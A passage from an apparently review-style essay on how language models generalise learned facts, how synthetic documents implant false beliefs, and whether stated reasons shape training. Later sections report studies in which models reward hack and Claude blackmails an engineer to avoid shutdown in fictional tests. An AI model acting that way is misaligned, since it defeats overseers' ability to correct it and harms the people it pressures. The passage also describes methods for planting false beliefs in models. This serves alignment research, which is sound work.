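- Downstream components take the result, "Tokyo", and turn it into "Japanese".

Upstream and downstream components, which the researchers call extractive structures, exist before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only has to store the new fact in a form these components can use.

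If this is right, the layer that stores a fact should determine which questions it can help answer. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B while freezing either its first 24 layers or its last 8. The new fact was the first step in some questions, as with John Doe's language, and the second step in others. For an example of the second kind, after learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, where 0 is the top.

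| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could still recall the new facts perfectly when either group of layers was frozen. But facts in the early layers were of little use as a second step, and facts in the late layers were of little use as a first step. In the latter case, the layers that would have used the fact had already run.

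Feng and colleagues also suggest how pretraining could create extractive structures. If a model has already learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence that follows from that fact, it can either memorise the sentence or learn to derive it from the fact. The model can derive the sentence only if it learned the fact first, so the order of the training text should matter.

In one experiment, researchers trained a pretrained model further on statements with invented verbs. Tokyo was paired with the tiger, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some versions of the model were trained on all the "dax" facts before their implications, some on a mix of the two, and some on the implications first. All of them learned both kinds of statement. But when the researchers then taught them "dax" facts about new people, the versions trained on the implications first were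 much worse at inferring the "wug" statements.

The most direct test moved the extractive structures from one model to another. The researchers first trained a model on a set of facts, F, and then on the implications of F. They trained a second copy on F′, in which the same people had different cities, and added to it the change in weights that the first model had undergone while learning the implications:

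W(new) = W(F′) + [W(F, then implications) − W(F)]

The new model had never trained on the implications of F′, yet the average rank of the correct implication improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the researchers transferred the change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, and the rank was 8.38. The transferred weights must therefore have contained a method for deriving implications from stored facts. They also contained some memorised answers, since the new model partly reproduced the implications of the old facts.

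The order experiment gave similar results in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models of similar size. However, it only simulates pretraining by training an existing model further, and the two-step generalisation often appeared only at certain learning rates. The theory may also explain why models draw some conclusions and not others, as in the reversal curse. If the theory applies to causal claims, a model would best learn to use them from text that first states what causes what and later describes the consequences.

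### Teaching a claim that the model thinks is false

The claim about Munich's animal in an imaginary novel does not conflict with anything a model has learned. Many other claims do, and researchers often teach these through synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the claim as true, and researchers train the first model on them as in pretraining.

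Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe newly taught claims. They taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Because the model was already post-trained, their results don't show how a base model would respond.

The researchers defined depth of belief by three properties. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when a question does not mention it. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should program a smart oven for the higher temperature and estimate higher maintenance costs for bakeries. The second is robustness, or whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. To test this, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in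 a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements, as measured by linear probes.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and looked like true knowledge to the strictest probe |
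| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held, and 3 of 5 such claims looked like true knowledge |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held when challenged, but the probe could usually detect it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed when challenged, and the probe could usually detect it |

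The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. By contrast, in a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking barely lowered belief in six false claims.

The strictest probe's results are hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained it on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate false claims from true ones, including true claims they had taught in the same way. Even if the probe succeeds, the model may still believe the false claim, because the probe may have detected something else, such as the unusually high number of words for surprise in the synthetic documents.

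The best predictor of success was the model's prior, the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training. On most tests, this prior accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief after training. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the results less well.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about a claim almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes knowledge usable. It made no clear difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

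Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept any claim placed in a particular part of its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the model treated the new claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Under pressure, it gave up a claim more easily than a model trained on documents about that claim. The experiment suggests that a model can learn a general habit of accepting claims, although the same program generated the training and test claims.

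### Beliefs that spread too little or too far

A belief can pass all these tests and still not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking, in which a model cheats a flawed automatic check, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. To try to prevent this, the researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

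The model endorsed the idea in every test of belief, including debates. But after it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A prompt that called the cheating acceptable during training did prevent the spread. In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it before, and later training brought out those views.

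Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. They tested few associations, so this may not hold generally. If it does hold for a model's default assumptions about causes, documents that explain the post hoc fallacy might teach the model to describe the fallacy correctly without stopping it from inferring causes from time order in new training data.

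The opposite problem is a change that spreads to unrelated claims. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents can make a model worse at telling fact from fiction. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%. Beginning each document with a special marker, as Slocum and colleagues did, roughly halved this effect.

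The effect was also much smaller when the researchers trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. The Tyrell Corporation's chance of being real then rose only to 18%, and Harry Potter's to 25%. In a separate test with five false claims, this method taught the claims slightly less strongly (82 compared with 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the spread to made-up names. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training an already post-trained model, and less from the claims themselves.

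### What a test on causal claims would need

None of the relations that Mehri and Schütze describe, such as a company's headquarters or a town's elevation, is causal. The other studies of generalisation used similar facts, such as capitals, languages and the positions of cities. Slocum and colleagues come closest to a causal test. The claim about Roman concrete gives a cause for its self-repair, and another of their claims credits a drug for the nerve disease ALS with strong results in clinical trials. But they don't compare causal claims with other kinds. Their "causal implications" test measures whether the model reasons from a claim of any kind to its effects, for example with a question about safety rules in bakeries that use hotter ovens.

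The relabelling experiment would be easy to adapt to causal facts. Researchers could group diseases by cause, such as bacteria, viruses, parasites, faulty genes and missing nutrients, and assign each group a random animal as its label. They could then train a model on the labels for some of the diseases and test it on the rest. As a comparison, they could group the same diseases by the organ they affect. If linear readability predicted generalisation equally well for both groupings, stored causal facts would seem to work like other facts.

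That experiment would not show whether a model treats a new claim as causal. To test this, researchers could write two sets of documents about an invented sealing compound and pump failures. One set would explain that the compound makes pumps fail. The other would explain that pumps with the compound fail more often only because old factories use both the compound and worn-out pumps. Pumps with the compound would fail more often in both sets, but using the compound would raise the risk of failure only in the first. The researchers would then ask about types of pump that the documents never mention, and whether removing the compound would prevent failures. If a model said that removing it would help regardless of which set it was taught, it would have learned the correlation and assumed the causal link by default.

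To study contradictions, researchers would also need causal and non-causal claims that the model finds equally plausible before training. Otherwise, a difference in belief could reflect different priors. Some of the causal claims should be that a treatment works, and others that it does nothing. If models expect treatments to work, as their ratings of useless drugs may suggest, claims that a treatment works should be easier to teach. The test should also include unrelated causal claims, in case the training makes the model more likely to accept causal claims in general. The researchers should use base models from several pretraining runs, because Yang and Park's results suggest that a single run could be misleading.

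## Does being told the reason change what a model learns?

A stated reason can change what a model learns, mainly when the training examples fit several rules equally well. In small game-playing agents, explanations determined which of three equally useful features the agents relied on. Large language models have behaved better in new situations after training on good reasons for an action, though the texts with reasons usually differed in other ways. A few examples that contradict the reason can override it. In most of the work on large models, the reason is a motive for good conduct, so the results are only indirect evidence about causal assumptions.

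In the factory example, no one could tell from a thousand logs whether the valve or falling pressure stopped the pump. The engineer could settle it with one sentence, "the pump stops because the pressure falls". Such a sentence might help a network in training by selecting among the rules it was already likely to learn. Or it might help only by making the training text longer and more varied, in which case other additions should help just as much. Researchers can test this by keeping the examples and amount of text the same and changing only the reason.

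### Explanations that single out one feature

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) came close to this design in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in simple 2D and 3D game worlds. Each room contained four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green one.

In one version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so all three features predicted the reward perfectly. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Some agents also had to predict a sentence explaining why a choice was right or wrong. For each of these agents, the explanations mentioned only one of the three features. The agents never received the explanations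 as input, so they didn't need them in the test.

Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Those trained with explanations chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time, although the reward had depended no more on that feature than on the other two. Extra text alone can't account for this, since agents given similar amounts of explanation learned three different rules. In other experiments with the same kind of task, explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit. Training the agents to reconstruct the images they saw, which supplies far more information than explanations do, did not replace them either.

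The idea that explanations select among plausible rules doesn't fully fit these results. In the ordinary 2D task, agents without explanations generally failed to learn shape or texture, so these rules were hardly available to select. The agents also started with no knowledge of language, and learning to predict words like "square" probably taught them to represent shape. If so, the explanations worked partly by making shape easier to extract, as in the experiment that Lovering and colleagues proposed.

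Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In one task, only one feature determined the reward, and it changed from episode to episode. The agent had three trials in which it could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and then a final trial without the wand, worth ten times as much. Agents trained only on rewards did not learn the task, but those also trained to predict explanations learned to make an object unique in one feature, check whether choosing it earned a reward, and use the result in the final trial.

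#### Learning from someone else's experiments

These agents could act on their surroundings during training, but a language model in pretraining only reads. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained agents only to imitate recorded expert behaviour. When all three features were confounded, these passive agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned.

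Passive learners don't always need explanations. In another experiment, an agent learned by imitating an expert that set each of five variables in turn to find out what it affected, then used the results to maximise one of them. The training data never included a system in which variable D influenced variable E, but the agent still discovered that link when it ran its own experiments in new systems, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Imitating records of experiments can therefore teach a general method for finding causes. Text contains such records, although the causal parrots argument treats it as purely observational.

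Lampinen and colleagues then turned the wand game into text for Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights. The prompt contained four worked episodes, in which one of the three features was never the right one. The model could apply the method to that feature only when the episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both.

Chinchilla had no post-training, so it must have learned to use explanations in this way during pretraining. But the model also wrote its own explanations and reasoning during the test, which may have helped it work through the new episode, in addition to any effect on what it inferred from the examples.

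### Examples with and without reasons

Large assistants start with many more assumptions than these small agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's finding that its own models, when given a strong goal in fictional tests, sometimes pursued it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

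The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and kept only the responses in which the AI behaved well. For some datasets, they added instructions while generating the responses, then removed those instructions before training. The best set of instructions asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics.

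| Additional training data | Amount of text | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good choices with more ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is large, and the pattern was similar when all the datasets had the same number of examples. But the instructions also promoted honesty and deference to human decisions, so the responses may have expressed different values as well as more reasoning. The ordinary responses also contained some reasoning, as a printed sample analyses the situation at some length.

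The advice data add to this doubt. Claude wrote a first answer to each user and then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely below the starting point. The first answers came from a model already prompted to follow the constitution, so they presumably gave reasons too. The quality of the reasons, or of the advice itself, seems to have mattered more than whether the answers gave reasons.

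A cleaner comparison uses the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) includes one for inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour so that it behaves well without that prompt. The bad behaviour can return when the prompt is used again. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included the reasoning, and 6.3% of the time after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first.

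So about four fifths of the improvement remained without any visible reasons. The reasoning may have improved the answers, and the model could learn from those answers alone. However, a model produced this reasoning before it answered, whereas Kutasov and colleagues studied explanations addressed to the user.

#### Results on separate audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on situations that closely resembled the original tests improved scores on those tests but not on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

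This result is often relevant to claims about reasons, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The larger dataset of test-like situations apparently also contained ethical reasoning. The advice data differed from it because a human user faced the dilemma and the topics were different. Variety can also help by itself. When the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to their reinforcement learning tasks, the model improved faster on the original tests, even though the users' requests were unchanged.

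In another experiment, training on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described characters' reasons as well as their actions, but the researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

The researchers attribute the original problem to pretraining. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about how AIs behave in such stories, much of it from science fiction. As evidence, they cite that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the documents and stories change which character the model expects to play.

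### Documents that explain a motive

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether reasons can change what a model learns from examples. They trained models first on documents that link a behaviour to a motive, and then on examples of the behaviour. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, summarise the result as showing that reasons can improve generalisation compared with the behaviours alone.

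In one experiment, one model was trained on documents that linked a preference for cream cheese to affordability, and another on documents that linked it to America. If the reason changes how a model interprets examples, later training on examples of that preference should make the first model favour affordable things in general and the second favour American ones. But documents about affordability could also make a model favour affordable things without any cream cheese examples.

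Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment in a way that separates these possibilities. For a trait T, such as pro-American sentiment, they compared models with and without the documents (D) and the examples (E):

interaction = T(D and E) − T(E only) − T(D only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model scores 0.30 with neither, 0.45 with the documents alone and 0.35 with the examples alone. If the two effects simply add, the model with both should score 0.50. If it scores 0.70, the interaction is 0.20, which means that the combination had an effect that neither part had alone. They found the following interactions:

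| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions were clearly above zero, Gemma's for America was barely above zero, and the other five could be due to chance. Only Granite showed a clear effect for both motives. The documents alone often changed the models' attitudes, which means much of the apparent success did not depend on the examples.

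Even a positive interaction can be misleading. After the America documents, OLMo was less pro-American with the cream cheese examples than without them. Its interaction is positive only because the examples lowered the score even more in the version without documents, so it is weak evidence that OLMo came to treat a taste for cream cheese as a sign of patriotism.

Baines and colleagues also re-tested models that Li and colleagues had released, using scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 67% before the extra training, 48% after training on examples with written-out reasoning, and 3% when training on the documents came before the examples. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 51%, 14% and 11%. The benefit for Qwen2.5 is large, but without a version trained only on the documents, we can't tell whether the documents changed what the model learned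 from the examples.

### When the examples contradict the motive

For their main stress test, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work. The other described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Both sets followed the same plan of titles and formats and contained the same amount of text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 ambiguous examples, in which both motives led to the same choice.

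When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents and maximised profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. Because the two sets of documents were so closely matched, more varied text can't explain the opposite results. But the documents gave both the rule the dispatchers followed and the reason for it, so the result doesn't show the effect of the reason alone.

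The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximised profit 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues call the effect of the documents brittle, and for a developer it is, because real training data contain mistakes. But a Bayesian learner could reasonably switch too, because after the replacement the profit rule fitted all 8,192 examples and the charter fitted only 8,028. RoBERTa similarly stopped relying on superficial cues when a small share of sentences contradicted them.

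In conversation, the model still recalled and endorsed the charter's rules about as much as the version trained only on ambiguous examples. The documents also still had some effect in the replication with Qwen2.5. With 2% contrary examples, misaligned behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in the model with documents, but was 65% in the model without them.

### Rules that are explained but never shown

A reason would be most useful if it let a model infer rules that its examples don't cover. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

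Some of these documents included worked cases that applied the two missing clauses. Replacing these cases with an equal amount of general description reduced the benefit in both models. The models therefore learned less from explanation alone than from explanation with examples. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, use of the rules that appeared only in documents declined during fine-tuning on the other rules.

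The effect also depends on the kind of later training. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 26B on the ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

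By contrast, the benefits of the constitution documents in *Teaching Claude Why* lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas the rewards in the dispatch task were equally compatible with profit. Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

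Anthropic's researchers have remained cautious since reporting their successes in May 2026. That December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
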